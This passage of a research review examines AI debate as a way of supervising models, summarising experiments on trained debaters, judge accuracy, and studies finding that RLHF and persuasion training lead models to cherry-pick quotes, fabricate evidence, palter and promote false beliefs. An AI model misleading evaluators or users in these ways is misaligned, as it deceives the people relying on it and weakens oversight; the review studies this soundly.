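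Every debater in the comparison used best-of-16, so the results do not show that optimization improved the quotes. Repeating the quotes-only condition with the plain model would show whether selecting for persuasiveness makes the quotes more or less informative. Removing the arguments also removes some ways to mislead with a true quote. In the Tangier debate, for example, the debater needed its own words to attribute the speech to Paul.

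### Training a debater to win

Arnesen and colleagues were the first to find that training debaters to win makes the judge more accurate. Ansh Radhakrishnan had tried this in 2023, training Claude on one-turn debates with reinforcement learning, but found no significant improvement.

When Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, the scoring procedure described earlier gave a target probability P that speech y₀ was better than speech y₁. The model has an implied preference of its own:

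P_θ = σ(β(log[π_θ(y₀|x) / π_ref(y₀|x)] − log[π_θ(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)])).

In this formula, x is the prompt, which includes the story and the debate so far. π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to a speech, and π_ref is the probability that the starting model gives to it. If training has raised the probability of y₀ more than that of y₁, P_θ is above one half. The main part of the training loss measures how far this preference is from the target:

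H(P, P_θ) = −P log P_θ − (1 − P) log(1 − P_θ).

The constant β, which the researchers set to 0.5, controls how strongly training discourages drift from the starting model. A second, much smaller part of the loss raises the probability the model gives the better speech in absolute terms. Standard DPO uses only which speech scored higher, as if P were always 1 for the winner. The researchers also used the size of the difference in scores, which produced debaters that won more often.

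Since the loss does not refer to quotations, any change in how a debater quotes comes from what sways the judge.

Before the researchers trained the GPT-4-Turbo judge, it sided with consultants 72% of the time, even though the consultants were right only half the time and had not yet been trained to persuade it. Correcting this made consultancy a stronger baseline to compare debate against.

The test used 433 questions, and each side made two speeches. The starting model, which had only learned to imitate transcripts, won 31% of its debates against other versions saved during training. The fully trained model won 67%, and it beat the starting model 82.5% of the time. The judge was four percentage points more accurate when the fully trained model debated a copy of itself than when the starting model did, a small gain that is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants also became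 more persuasive, as their win rate rose from 36% to about 50%, but the judge became no more accurate. Across all the saved versions, judge accuracy averaged 77% for debate and 68% for consultancy.

A smaller experiment isolates the effect of training against an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues trained another set of debaters and consultants to make one speech each. The judge then read one speech for each answer, written either by two debaters or by two consultants. Nobody could reply, so only the training differed. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with both. In the second half of training, it was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, though the difference from the final consultant was not statistically significant. Competition during training had apparently taught the debaters to write more useful speeches.

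The fully trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the starting model's. The trained consultant used about 70% fewer quotes than it did at the start, but the counts varied so much that the drop is barely statistically significant. Formatting may also explain some of the drop. In one printed example, the trained consultant uses ordinary quotation marks instead of the tags, so a count of tagged quotations would miss its quotes. Of the material the trained consultant quoted in its second speech, 98% had already appeared in its first.

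Arnesen and colleagues also checked whether their models had merely learned the weaknesses of one judge by giving the same speeches to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, which they had not trained to judge. Win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that consultants had learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained with.

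The high correlation for debaters makes a narrow kind of judge hacking unlikely. It does not rule out misleading selection, because a quotation taken out of context is likely to mislead any judge who has not read the story, and GPT-4o could not read it either. A judge with access to the story would be a better check for misleading selection.

### Before and after training, in the printed debates

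Arnesen and colleagues print debates on two randomly selected questions, once with the starting model and once with the fully trained model. Two questions are too few to establish a trend, but the transcripts let readers see the text behind the word counts.

One debate is about how many times a Mrs. Perkins runs into an actress named Darling. The debater for "twice" has to show that they met in the lounge. Before training, it quotes a remark about making the best of things, which does not mention Darling. After training, it quotes the line in which Darling and her companion Carlton "strolled over and sat down across from her", which is much better evidence. The opponent then quotes the same line and claims that it describes a meeting between Darling and Carlton only. The selection of evidence is fine here, but the opponent's commentary is misleading, which fits the finding that judges do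 best with quotes alone.

The other question is whether Edmund wanted to ask his girlfriend Linda to live with him for a while or to marry him forever. The transcript does not label the correct answer, but every proposal Edmund rehearses is for a temporary arrangement. In one he asks her to be "provisionally mine", and in another he says he will need a wife "for at least a year or two". The quotations therefore support the first answer.

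Training improved the case for that answer. The starting model quoted one short sentence from a proposal, while the trained debater quotes the proposal at length and adds a line explaining that Linda would agree only to a "Non-P" (non-permanent, no progeny) marriage. A judge who has not read the story learns a good deal from that line.

The case for the wrong answer also changed. The starting model quoted a complete sentence in which Edmund reflects that he loves Linda in more than a Non-P way. The sentence opens with his remark that he would not have admitted this even to her, which makes it poor evidence of what he planned to ask. The other debater used this to argue that a private thought is not a proposal. The trained debater quoted only the second half of the sentence, which omits that remark but still matches the story word for word. Its opponent did not restore the missing half. Instead,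 it falsely claimed that Edmund's love is no more than Non-P and that one of the other side's genuine quotations does not appear in the story.

The debater may have cut the sentence there by accident, rather than having learned to do so because it helps. Both trained debaters are careless about where their quotations begin, and the one with the better answer starts a quotation in the middle of Linda's name. Either way, a count of quoted words does not distinguish the informative line about Non-P marriages from the shortened confession.

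Some of the additional quotation is padding. The trained debater arguing for permanent marriage twice quoted a long passage in which Edmund kicks a broken lift door. But the starting model often filled its speeches by repeating the same few sentences. Quoting almost any part of the story would give the judge more information than that repetition, so a debater could have produced the four-point gain without getting better at choosing passages.

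In a third debate, between copies of the fully trained model, the question is why a family is travelling through space. One debater says they are missionaries who want to colonize planets, and quotes a woman named Reba on building up a community and having all the babies they want. The other says they want to make money, and quotes Grampa's boast that he made a hundred million dollars. Each accuses the other of misinterpreting its quotation, and both accusations have some merit, since Reba does not mention a mission and Grampa is talking about money he has already made. Neither quotation gives the family's reason for setting out, so a judge can't tell from them which answer is right.

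### Better judges and better liars

Supporters predict more quotation and higher accuracy, but both could also occur while debaters become more skilful at misleading selection when they have the wrong answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a debater starts with an Elo rating of 50 when it has the correct answer and −50 when it has the wrong one. In debates between copies, the judge is right 64% of the time. Training raises the two ratings to 250 and 50, and the judge is now right 76% of the time. But the debater has also become better at defending wrong answers. Against the original debater arguing for the correct answer, it used to win 36% of debates and would now win 50%.

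The quotation counts cannot show whether this happened, because both teams pooled quotations from debaters with correct and wrong answers. However, Khan and colleagues found a result that points towards it. The scoring model's ratings of the 16 drafts for each speech varied much more when the debater had the wrong answer, so picking the best draft discards many weak arguments for wrong answers. Something similar happened in consultancy, where consultants arguing for wrong answers gained the most.

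Supporters can reply that a better case for the wrong answer does no harm if the case for the right answer improves even more. This is correct for a judge who always hears two equally skilled debaters, and the accuracy results are then the right measure. The argument does not apply when a trained debater's opponent is weaker or absent.

The choice of questions also favours the supporters' main premise. Khan and colleagues used only questions on which every careful reader had agreed, and a story that leads every careful reader to the same answer very likely contains passages that support that answer well. The wrong answers were not easy to refute, though, since the researchers report that the stories contain many quotes that make them look true. The experiments fairly test whether debaters can find good evidence when it exists, but provide much less information about how often it exists.

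When the team announced its results online, a commenter objected that the abstract overstated them. The abstract said that debate "consistently helps" models and people answer questions, but didn't mention that this result came from one dataset, where debaters and judges differed in what they had read, not in how well they could reason. The commenter also knew of negative results elsewhere, and thought readers should conclude only that the team had found a case where debate works well.

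The researchers largely agreed. They replied that they had tested the link between debaters' ratings and judge accuracy only on these stories, and that debate needed testing in other domains. They also pointed to an appendix describing their failures on other tasks and promised to revise the abstract. The published version names the dataset and adds that the judges are "otherwise as capable" as the debaters. Another commenter had asked them to change "leads" to "led" in the title, to describe their experiments rather than debate in general, but they kept the original wording.

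## The case that it teaches debaters to mislead with true evidence

Critics doubt that training debaters to persuade will reliably help right answers more than wrong ones. A debater earns its reward by changing what the judge believes, whether or not the new belief is true.

When researchers assign two debaters opposing answers to a question, one has to defend a wrong answer. If that debater gives a fair account of the evidence, it will lose unless the judge or its opponent makes a mistake. To win regularly, it has to leave the judge with a false belief. Inventing quotations stops working once software checks them. The debater can still misdescribe the passages it quotes, but its opponent can challenge the description. Leaving a passage out is safer, because the judge sees only verified quotes and no sign that anything is missing.

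Suppose that, in the earlier example with ten passages, the reward equals the judge's confidence in the debater's answer. A debater arguing for the wrong answer without an opponent gets 0.06 by showing all ten passages and 0.89 by showing only the three that support that answer. An opponent reduces the gain from selecting evidence but does not remove it. If each side shows one passage, the debater with the wrong answer gets 0.5 with a passage that supports its answer and 0.2 with one that doesn't. Training on the verdict therefore makes selective use of evidence more likely, even if the model doesn't intend to mislead anyone. In self-play, the same model argues both sides, so it gets as much practice defending wrong answers as right ones.

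The debater with the correct answer also gains by leaving out contrary passages, but its omissions push the judge towards the truth. If the argument is right, both debaters will become more selective, but either could gain more. In Khan and colleagues' consultancies, wrong answers gained more.

### Convincing arguments for wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary preference training has this effect. They distinguish three rewards:

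- R* is 1 if the model's output is correct and 0 otherwise.
- R_human is 1 if a person with limited time judges the output correct.
- R_train is an automatic score that stands in for human judgement during training, because asking people about every output would cost too much.

Training raises R_train, the automatic score. If that score has the same weaknesses as human judgment, the model can raise both R_train and R_human while R* stays the same. Most earlier experiments had produced misleading models on purpose, for example by instructing them to deceive. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether models would become misleading when nobody intended it.

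Their main experiment is a close relative of the debate studies. Khan and two of his co-authors took part, and it uses the same kind of two-answer questions from QuALITY. The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model, to imitate answers and arguments from the human debates that Michael and his co-authors had collected.
2. They built two reward models. The task-specific one learned from people's judgements of arguments in Khan's experiments. The general one learned from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare two models' replies and pick the better one.
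3. They used reinforcement learning to train the model against each reward.
4. They hired 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, to judge the model's outputs from before and after training on 250 questions.

The evaluators had three minutes per question and could refer to the passage. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one, and did not know which version of the model they were judging. The model chose which answer to defend, so, unlike a consultant, it never had to argue for a false one.

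| What evaluators did | Task-specific reward: before | After | General reward: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged the output | 42.9% | 58.5% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Accepted a wrong answer as correct | 41.0% | 65.1% | 46.7% | 70.2% |

Evaluators approved the model's outputs more often after training, by 6.0 percentage points with the task-specific reward and 9.4 with the general one, but its answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The false-positive rate, in the second row of the table, covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase comes from the arguments and not from a change in the questions. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

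Carelessness does not explain the result. Evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after training, and more than 70% of them made more errors after training, whichever reward was used. In a parallel programming experiment with experienced Python programmers as evaluators, the false-positive rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

The researchers also trained a version of the model directly on R*, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than with the other rewards. Its arguments were mostly unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. Since the training method was the same, the smaller rise in false positives suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the larger ones.

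### Picked evidence and invented evidence

The false-positive rates include both arguments that quotation checks would stop and arguments that they would let through. In one example, the model had to say whether characters called the Belphins are robots or an alien race. The correct answer is robots, but the model answered aliens both before and after training, each time quoting the story. Before training, it quoted a man insisting that everybody is happy, and the evaluator objected that this did not support the answer. After training, it quoted lines about an origin beyond the stars, and the evaluator accepted them as the evidence the answer needed. Wen and colleagues describe this as cherry-picking, and a check for matching words would not have caught it.

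Another example involves a question about open-access publishing, which makes research free to read. The trained model presented statistics on the economic benefits as quotations from the passage, but according to the researchers, it had fabricated them. The evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as a reason. Quotation checks are designed to catch such fabrications.

Four of the paper's printed examples depend on the model's evidence. The model invented evidence in three of them and used true evidence selectively in the fourth. The paper gives no count of how often it did each across all the arguments. The model also invented evidence before training, but less convincingly. These results don't show how far the false-positive rate would have risen if software had rejected invented quotations.

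Supporters of debate can reply that the experiment removed both of debate's protections. No software checked the quotations, and no opponent could quote the lines showing that the Belphins are robots. Unlike the judges in debate experiments, the evaluators could look at the passage. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and someone reading at a normal speed can cover perhaps a fifth of that in three minutes, so the evaluators still depended heavily on the model to show them where to look.

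### True statements that mislead shoppers

Paltering is misleading people with statements that are literally true. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models do this before and after RLHF. The paper uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth, and counts paltering as one form of it, along with empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words" and unverified claims. One example of paltering in the paper is a financial adviser who mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks.

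The main test used 1,200 shopping conversations. An assistant could see a table of each product's features, while the customer could see only the prices. RLHF had rewarded the assistant for satisfying users immediately. Another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then labelled each form of bullshit in the responses. Its instructions defined paltering as statements that are "technically true but intentionally omit key context or details".

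After RLHF, paltering increased by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. The increases were much smaller on two other sets of questions, with paltering rising by 7.9% in scenarios where assistants gave advice or promoted products and by 4.1% on political questions.

The researchers also estimated how much each form of bullshit harmed customers, using the regression

Y = β₀ + β_E E + β_W W + β_P P + β_U U + ε.

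The study's regression relates the value of a customer's decision to whether the response contained empty rhetoric, weasel words, paltering (misleading with partial truths) or unverified claims. The coefficient for paltering went from −0.49 before RLHF to −0.89 after it, so paltering was associated with a bigger loss to customers after training, with the other three forms held constant. The coefficient for unverified claims barely changed. This is the study's most direct support for the critics, because training seems to have made partial truths more damaging as well as more common.

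However, the assistant still made false statements. Before RLHF, one of the models, Llama-3-8B, claimed 11.8% of the time that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted when its table showed that it didn't. After RLHF, it did so 67.9% of the time. The experiment cannot show what the model would have done if false statements had stopped working.

The printed example of paltering also doesn't fully fit the definition, because it includes an unsupported claim. A customer asks for the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine particles. Options A and C have one and cost $363 and $302. Option B costs $268, but the table doesn't specify its filter. Before RLHF, the assistant recommends C. After RLHF, it recommends B as the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement", without mentioning that the filter type is unknown or that B is heavy and noisy. It also says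 that B is popular with customers, which nothing in the table supports.

People found paltering hard to identify. When the researchers asked ten people to label each of 30 responses, agreement on paltering was only 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI labeller matched the majority in 70% of cases, and in every one of the easier cases, where at least 80% of people agreed. The participants saw only the user's question and the assistant's response, so, like judges in the hidden-text setting, they often couldn't know what had been left out.

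In another test, which more closely resembles assigning a debater a side, the researchers told assistants to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests. Paltering by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rose by 9.7% without any additional training. A debater assigned to defend a wrong answer may therefore palter as soon as it receives its instructions, so a study of training has to measure the change from that baseline.

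In the shopping test, the customer heard from only one assistant, and no software compared the assistant's statements with the table. A rival could have pointed out that nobody knew what filter B contained.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories with accurate claims

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) gives the best available estimate of how far a model can move people towards a false belief if it mostly keeps to the facts. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory in a text conversation, and the participant rated it again. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

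In the first two experiments, the researchers let OpenAI's GPT-4o invent evidence. In the third, they told it to be accurate as well as persuasive and to use only truthful arguments. A model with web access scored GPT-4o's factual claims from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted those below 40 as false.

| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when arguing for the theory | Rise in belief after arguments for | Fall in belief after arguments against |
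|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, invention allowed | 26.5% | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard model, invention allowed | 22.8% | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Standard model, accurate claims only | 5.9% | 4.55 points | 10.98 points |

The accuracy instruction cut persuasion towards conspiracy theories by about 62%, from 11.9 points to 4.55. It made little difference to persuasion away from them. Part of the reduction, though, came from the model not doing what the researchers asked. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not try, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out accurate information. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. If x is the average rise in the others, then

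0.852x − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.55,

which makes x about 7.8 points. Costello and colleagues similarly found that when the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the effect it had when it could invent evidence.

Selection alone therefore accounted for at most about 4.55 points across all participants, or nearly 8 points when the model tried. It probably accounted for less, because a few claims were still false and the model could also persuade through its tone and reasoning. These limits apply only to this experiment. The researchers instructed the model to be accurate but did not train it to choose accurate claims that mislead, and a debater trained to do that might have a larger effect.

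They interpret the remainder as paltering, in which a model misleads with true claims by emphasizing suggestive facts, leaving out context or placing claims side by side so that they imply something false. They infer this from the accuracy of individual claims and did not measure what the model omitted. They found that belief rose by 11.5 points in the most accurate quarter of conversations with the standard model that was allowed to invent evidence. They ran that analysis after seeing the data, and the theories in those conversations may have had more true evidence in their favour.

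The comparison between the second and third experiments has weaknesses too. The researchers recruited participants for each experiment separately, and those in the third were about 11 years younger on average. The researchers had not registered the third experiment in advance, so they call its results exploratory.

Supporters of debate may also be encouraged that, when the model had to use accurate claims on both sides, it moved people more than twice as far away from conspiracy theories as towards them. Some of this difference comes from conversations in which the model refused to promote the theory. When those conversations and similar ones on the other side are excluded, arguments against the theories still moved people further, but only by about three points, a barely statistically significant difference.

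Each participant heard only one side during the persuasive conversation. Afterwards, those who had heard arguments for a theory had a second conversation, in which a model rebutted the false claims. In the experiment with the standard model and invented evidence, this lowered belief by 15.4 points, to slightly below where it had started. But the correction had two advantages that a debate opponent lacks. The participants had first read that the AI might have used false information, and the correcting model had seen the persuader's instructions. A rebuttal of false claims also has fewer claims to correct when most of the misleading ones are true.

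The fourth experiment used newer models but again let them invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points, and between 41% and 89% of their supporting claims were false. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. These results are much better evidence of the models' willingness to lie than of their ability to mislead with the truth.

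### More claims, fewer of them accurate

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports an experiment that included a method very close to best-of-N. In the experiment, 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with language models, and in some conversations a reward model chose each reply from at least 12 candidates. With open Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 points. The models also made about one more factual claim per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points.

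Instructions to use plenty of information had a larger effect on accuracy. With these instructions, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 factual claims per conversation, 62% of them accurate, compared with fewer than 10 claims, 78% of them accurate, with other instructions.

The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making more claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. If the same is true of debaters, quotation checks would remove the false claims but leave most of their persuasive power. This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where insisting on accuracy made a large difference. The difference may be that both sides of a political issue have plenty of true facts to draw on, while a false conspiracy theory has few. Wrong answers in a debate could resemble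 either case, depending on how much genuine evidence the source offers for them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) traces AI's advantage over champion debaters to how much information it can provide. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. Even after practising against the AI, the debaters were 4.1 points less persuasive than it was. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, which reduced its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when a larger share of its claims were inaccurate.

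Debate experiments usually give both sides the same word limit, so neither can win by saying more, which makes the findings on quantity less relevant to debate. Neither study included an opponent in the conversation or measured whether the claims gave a fair picture of the evidence as a whole.

### Rivals who never answer each other

Competition does not necessarily expose misleading claims. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. They instructed the models to stay truthful. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people who compared two competing messages, and training reinforced the message that most of them preferred.

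In most cases, the models became more successful and also produced more misleading or harmful content. The relative increases are large, but some of the underlying rates are small. With one training method, misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose by 14%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. Disinformation nearly tripled in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.66% to 4.79%, but fell in Llama's. Disinformation in campaign statements did not increase on average when El and Zou described the simulated audience by characteristics such as age and income instead of by biography.

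Most of the printed examples involve invention or exaggeration. Before training, one pitch for a watch case left out the material, but after training it praised the case's soft silicone, which is not in the product description. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78. A reader could catch both errors by checking the source.

Another, more basic difference from debate is that the two models wrote about the same product, candidate or news story, and neither saw or answered the other's message. Both sellers wanted the customer to like the watch case, so neither had any reason to mention its faults.

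## Whether an opponent can supply what was left out

Supporters of debate expect selective quotation to be mostly harmless because debaters, unlike El and Zou's sellers, answer each other. If one debater leaves out a passage that would change the judge's mind, the other has a strong incentive to quote it.

To correct an omission, the opponent has to find the missing passage in the source, show it to the judge and be believed. If any step fails, the omission goes uncorrected, so the process can be unreliable even when each step is moderately reliable. In a hypothetical case where each step succeeded 80% of the time, the opponent would correct only about half of all omissions (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

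### Finding the missing passage

In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges chose the wrong answer in 161 of 953 judgements. They were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. For each mistake, the researchers read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, then labelled one or more causes.

| What went wrong | Misjudged consultancies | Misjudged debates |
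|---|---|---|
| The judge could not get key evidence out of a consultant with the wrong answer | 74% | – |
| The side with the correct answer chose poor quotes | 13% | 67% |
| The debater with the correct answer did not respond adequately to its opponent | – | 26% |
| Quotes could not easily demonstrate the correct answer | 5% | 26% |
| The judge misread the exchange or overlooked key evidence | 11% | 25% |

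Consultancies mostly failed because the consultant quoted passages that seemed to support its wrong answer and avoided those that would have disproved it, and the judge's questions did not bring out the missing passages. Critics of persuasion training fear this kind of failure.

In the misjudged debates, the opponent with the correct answer often failed to use a quote in the story that clearly proved that answer or disproved the other side's claim. Some debaters repeated quotes from earlier rounds instead of presenting new ones. The percentages imply that judges got about 60 debates wrong, and that poor quotes contributed to about 40 of those, or 8% of all the debates.

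If judges go wrong mainly because the honest side overlooks its best evidence, that favors training, since a debater that searches better should make judges more accurate. Khan and colleagues conclude that the debaters are what limits accuracy.

However, these debaters already used best-of-16, in which a scoring model picks one of 16 drafts and cannot add the decisive passage if all of them omit it. Self-play training could do more because it changes which passages the debater quotes. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters that quoted far more of the story, but did not measure how often those debaters found the decisive passage.

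Another limitation of the error analysis is that the researchers examined only the debates that judges got wrong, and they knew the right answer when they did so. Debaters may have overlooked good quotes nearly as often in debates that judges got right. A better search for quotes would also help the debater with the wrong answer, whose missed opportunities the researchers did not count.

### Showing it to the judge

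Two early experiments with people found that arguments for each side did not help readers. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to defend either the correct answer or a wrong one to questions from QuALITY, which the later debate experiments also used. Each writer produced an argument of up to 500 characters and selected one to three short quotes from the story. Each time a judge picked their answer, writers earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, since wrong answers are harder to defend.

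The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question and could look at the whole story. On the largest group of questions, about half of them, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone. Adding both sides' quotes raised this to 73.3%. Adding the arguments as well gave 71.7%.

Quotes chosen by people who were paid to persuade helped judges, even though half of the quotes supported wrong answers. The writers' own words added nothing, which resembles the later finding that model judges did best with quotes alone. Each extra quote made judges about four percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, some from the start and others after finding them misleading.

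Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because they did not respond to each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this by adding a round of counter-arguments from ten professional writers. The 16 judges were the more accurate half of a larger pool and had up to five minutes for each judgement.

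The counter-arguments made no measurable difference to judges' accuracy. Judges were right 72.8% of the time after the opening arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. Judges who saw the quotes without arguments were right 74.8% of the time at both stages. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges gained by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 64.7%. But it rose almost as much without arguments, from 63.3% to 66.7%, so the extra quotes or time could explain the gain.

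Poor writing does not seem to be the reason. In a sample the researchers rated, counter-arguments for correct answers averaged 7.9 out of 10, and nine in ten clearly responded to the argument they were meant to answer.

In one published example, an opponent supplies the passage needed to rebut a misleading quotation. The question is what an alien ship is mainly concerned with. The wrong answer is that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending this answer quotes the ship's remark that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and suggests that such masters are probably bounty hunters. The opponent responds with the ship's statement that "My masters merely wish to question and examine you". The opponent also points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which is a strong objection, though no quotation can prove it.

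The other side also accuses its opponent of an omission, calling the argument for the correct answer deceptive because it fails to show the masters' ill intent. These judges could look at the story to decide which accusation was fair, but a judge in the hidden-text setting would have to decide from the quotes.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reached a much more favourable conclusion using questions from the same dataset. Its human debaters included members of New York University's debate team. The judge could question them and decided when to end the debate. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and debates were about a third shorter. The paper also found that judges were more accurate in debates, and less accurate in consultancies, with these human debaters than with less skilled AI ones.

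According to Arnesen and colleagues, the researchers in the later study attributed their different result to three design features: the debates could run longer, the judge could ask questions, and the judge had no access to the story. The two sets of experiments also used different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with giving a reader only the story and both sides' quotes, and found that arguments added nothing. The later study compared debate with having a judge hear from only one person, and found that an opponent helped a great deal. Both results make sense if an opponent is useful mainly for the evidence it brings, and much less for what it says about that evidence.

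The effect of skill also fits the supporters' view. Skill can help a consultant hide evidence, but in a debate it also makes an opponent more likely to expose what the other side has hidden. However, people differ from the AI debaters of 2023 in many ways besides skill, and nobody in this study trained a debater to win.

Judges also made avoidable mistakes. Khan and colleagues report that judges in the earlier study sometimes ended a debate or consultancy too soon, which in a debate could stop the opponent from producing the missing passage. Two of that study's researchers judged 36 of the human debates and got every one right, but they knew the experiment unusually well, so their record is closer to an upper limit than to what an ordinary judge would achieve.

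### Seeing both sides and hearing them reply

Irving and colleagues expected refutation to do much of the work in a debate. Arnesen and colleagues tested this by building up from consultancy to debate in stages:

- In single consultancy, the judge reads a case for one answer only.
- In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads a case for each answer on separate occasions, and the researchers average the results.
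- In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant has seen the other's.
- In debate, the judge reads both cases together, and each debater has read its opponent's opening speech before making its second.

Averaging can help even when each judgement is unreliable. Suppose the judge is 80% confident in the correct answer after reading the case for it, but only 40% confident after reading the case for the wrong answer. In single consultancy, the judge would be right after reading the first case and wrong after reading the second. Ensembled consultancy averages the two confidences to 60%, so the judge picks the correct answer.

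Across all the saved versions of the models, judges were right 68% of the time in single consultancy, 72% in ensembled consultancy, 75% in double consultancy and 77% in debate. Seven of the nine percentage points between single consultancy and debate came from giving the judge a case for each answer and letting it compare them. Everything else, including the replies and the effect of training against an opponent, accounts for the other two. Judges were as accurate in one-turn debates, which have no replies, as in two-turn debates.

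An opponent can supply missing evidence even without replying to the other debater. Both debaters write their opening speeches at the same time, so neither has seen the other's. If one leaves out a passage that counts against its answer, the other may still quote it because it supports the opposite answer.

A quotation taken out of context is different, because the opponent has to see it before explaining what is wrong with it. In the Tangier debate, for example, only a reply could have shown who was really speaking. If replies add little on average, either such quotations rarely decide the outcome or the replies are not good enough to correct them.

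The debaters may not be refuting each other effectively, or the judge may not benefit when they do. Arnesen and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Their debaters came from a small model, and the transcripts contain some bad replies, such as the false accusations in the debate about Edmund's proposal. A stronger model might make better use of its second speech.

Replies may matter more on difficult questions. The researchers sorted questions by whether their starting model chose to defend the right answer. When it did, judges were 0.3 percentage points more accurate in debate than in double consultancy. When it didn't, the difference was 3.7 points (65.7% versus 62.0%). Training could also explain this, since the debaters trained against an opponent and the double consultants trained alone.

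Adding more rounds doesn't seem to help model judges. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds between GPT-4-Turbo debaters using best-of-16 sampling, and model judges did best after one or two rounds. The GPT-4-Turbo judge remained about as accurate in longer debates, while the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge became significantly less accurate after the second round.

The researchers infer that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as a debate goes on, and they expect better quotes from its opponent to prevent this. In another of their measurements, however, the model that scored the drafts gave lower scores to arguments for wrong answers in later rounds and higher scores to arguments for correct ones. It scored each draft before a real opponent had answered it, though.

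People may use later rounds better than these models did. When the researchers surveyed 16 of their human judges, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% said that more than three rounds would be useful. The reported experiments with people did not vary the number of rounds to test this.

Letting judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference to the judges' accuracy, even though they could ask about anything that seemed to be missing. Judges don't know what to ask if they can't tell what a debater's silence on a point means.

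A judge's existing beliefs also affect whether an opponent can correct a false picture. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* compared debate with a single AI adviser on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate improved people's accuracy by 4% to 10% overall. The gain reached 15.2% among judges with mainstream beliefs, but was only 4.7% among sceptical judges who had started out wrong.

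### Whether the judge checks the critic

More recent experiments let the judge see everything, which separates whether the judge believes an opponent from whether the opponent can find and show evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, writes a solution. Another copy, the critic, decides whether it agrees and explains why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison case, the proposer defends its solution with no critic.

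The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything gets a low score. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five model pairs and had no measurable effect in the other two.

The critic helped only when it was better at recognising correct solutions than the judge was when reading the solution alone, and when the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs where debate did not help, the critic was not meaningfully better than the judge, and the judges often stopped checking. With only a proposer, the judge gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, that fell to 31%, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead.

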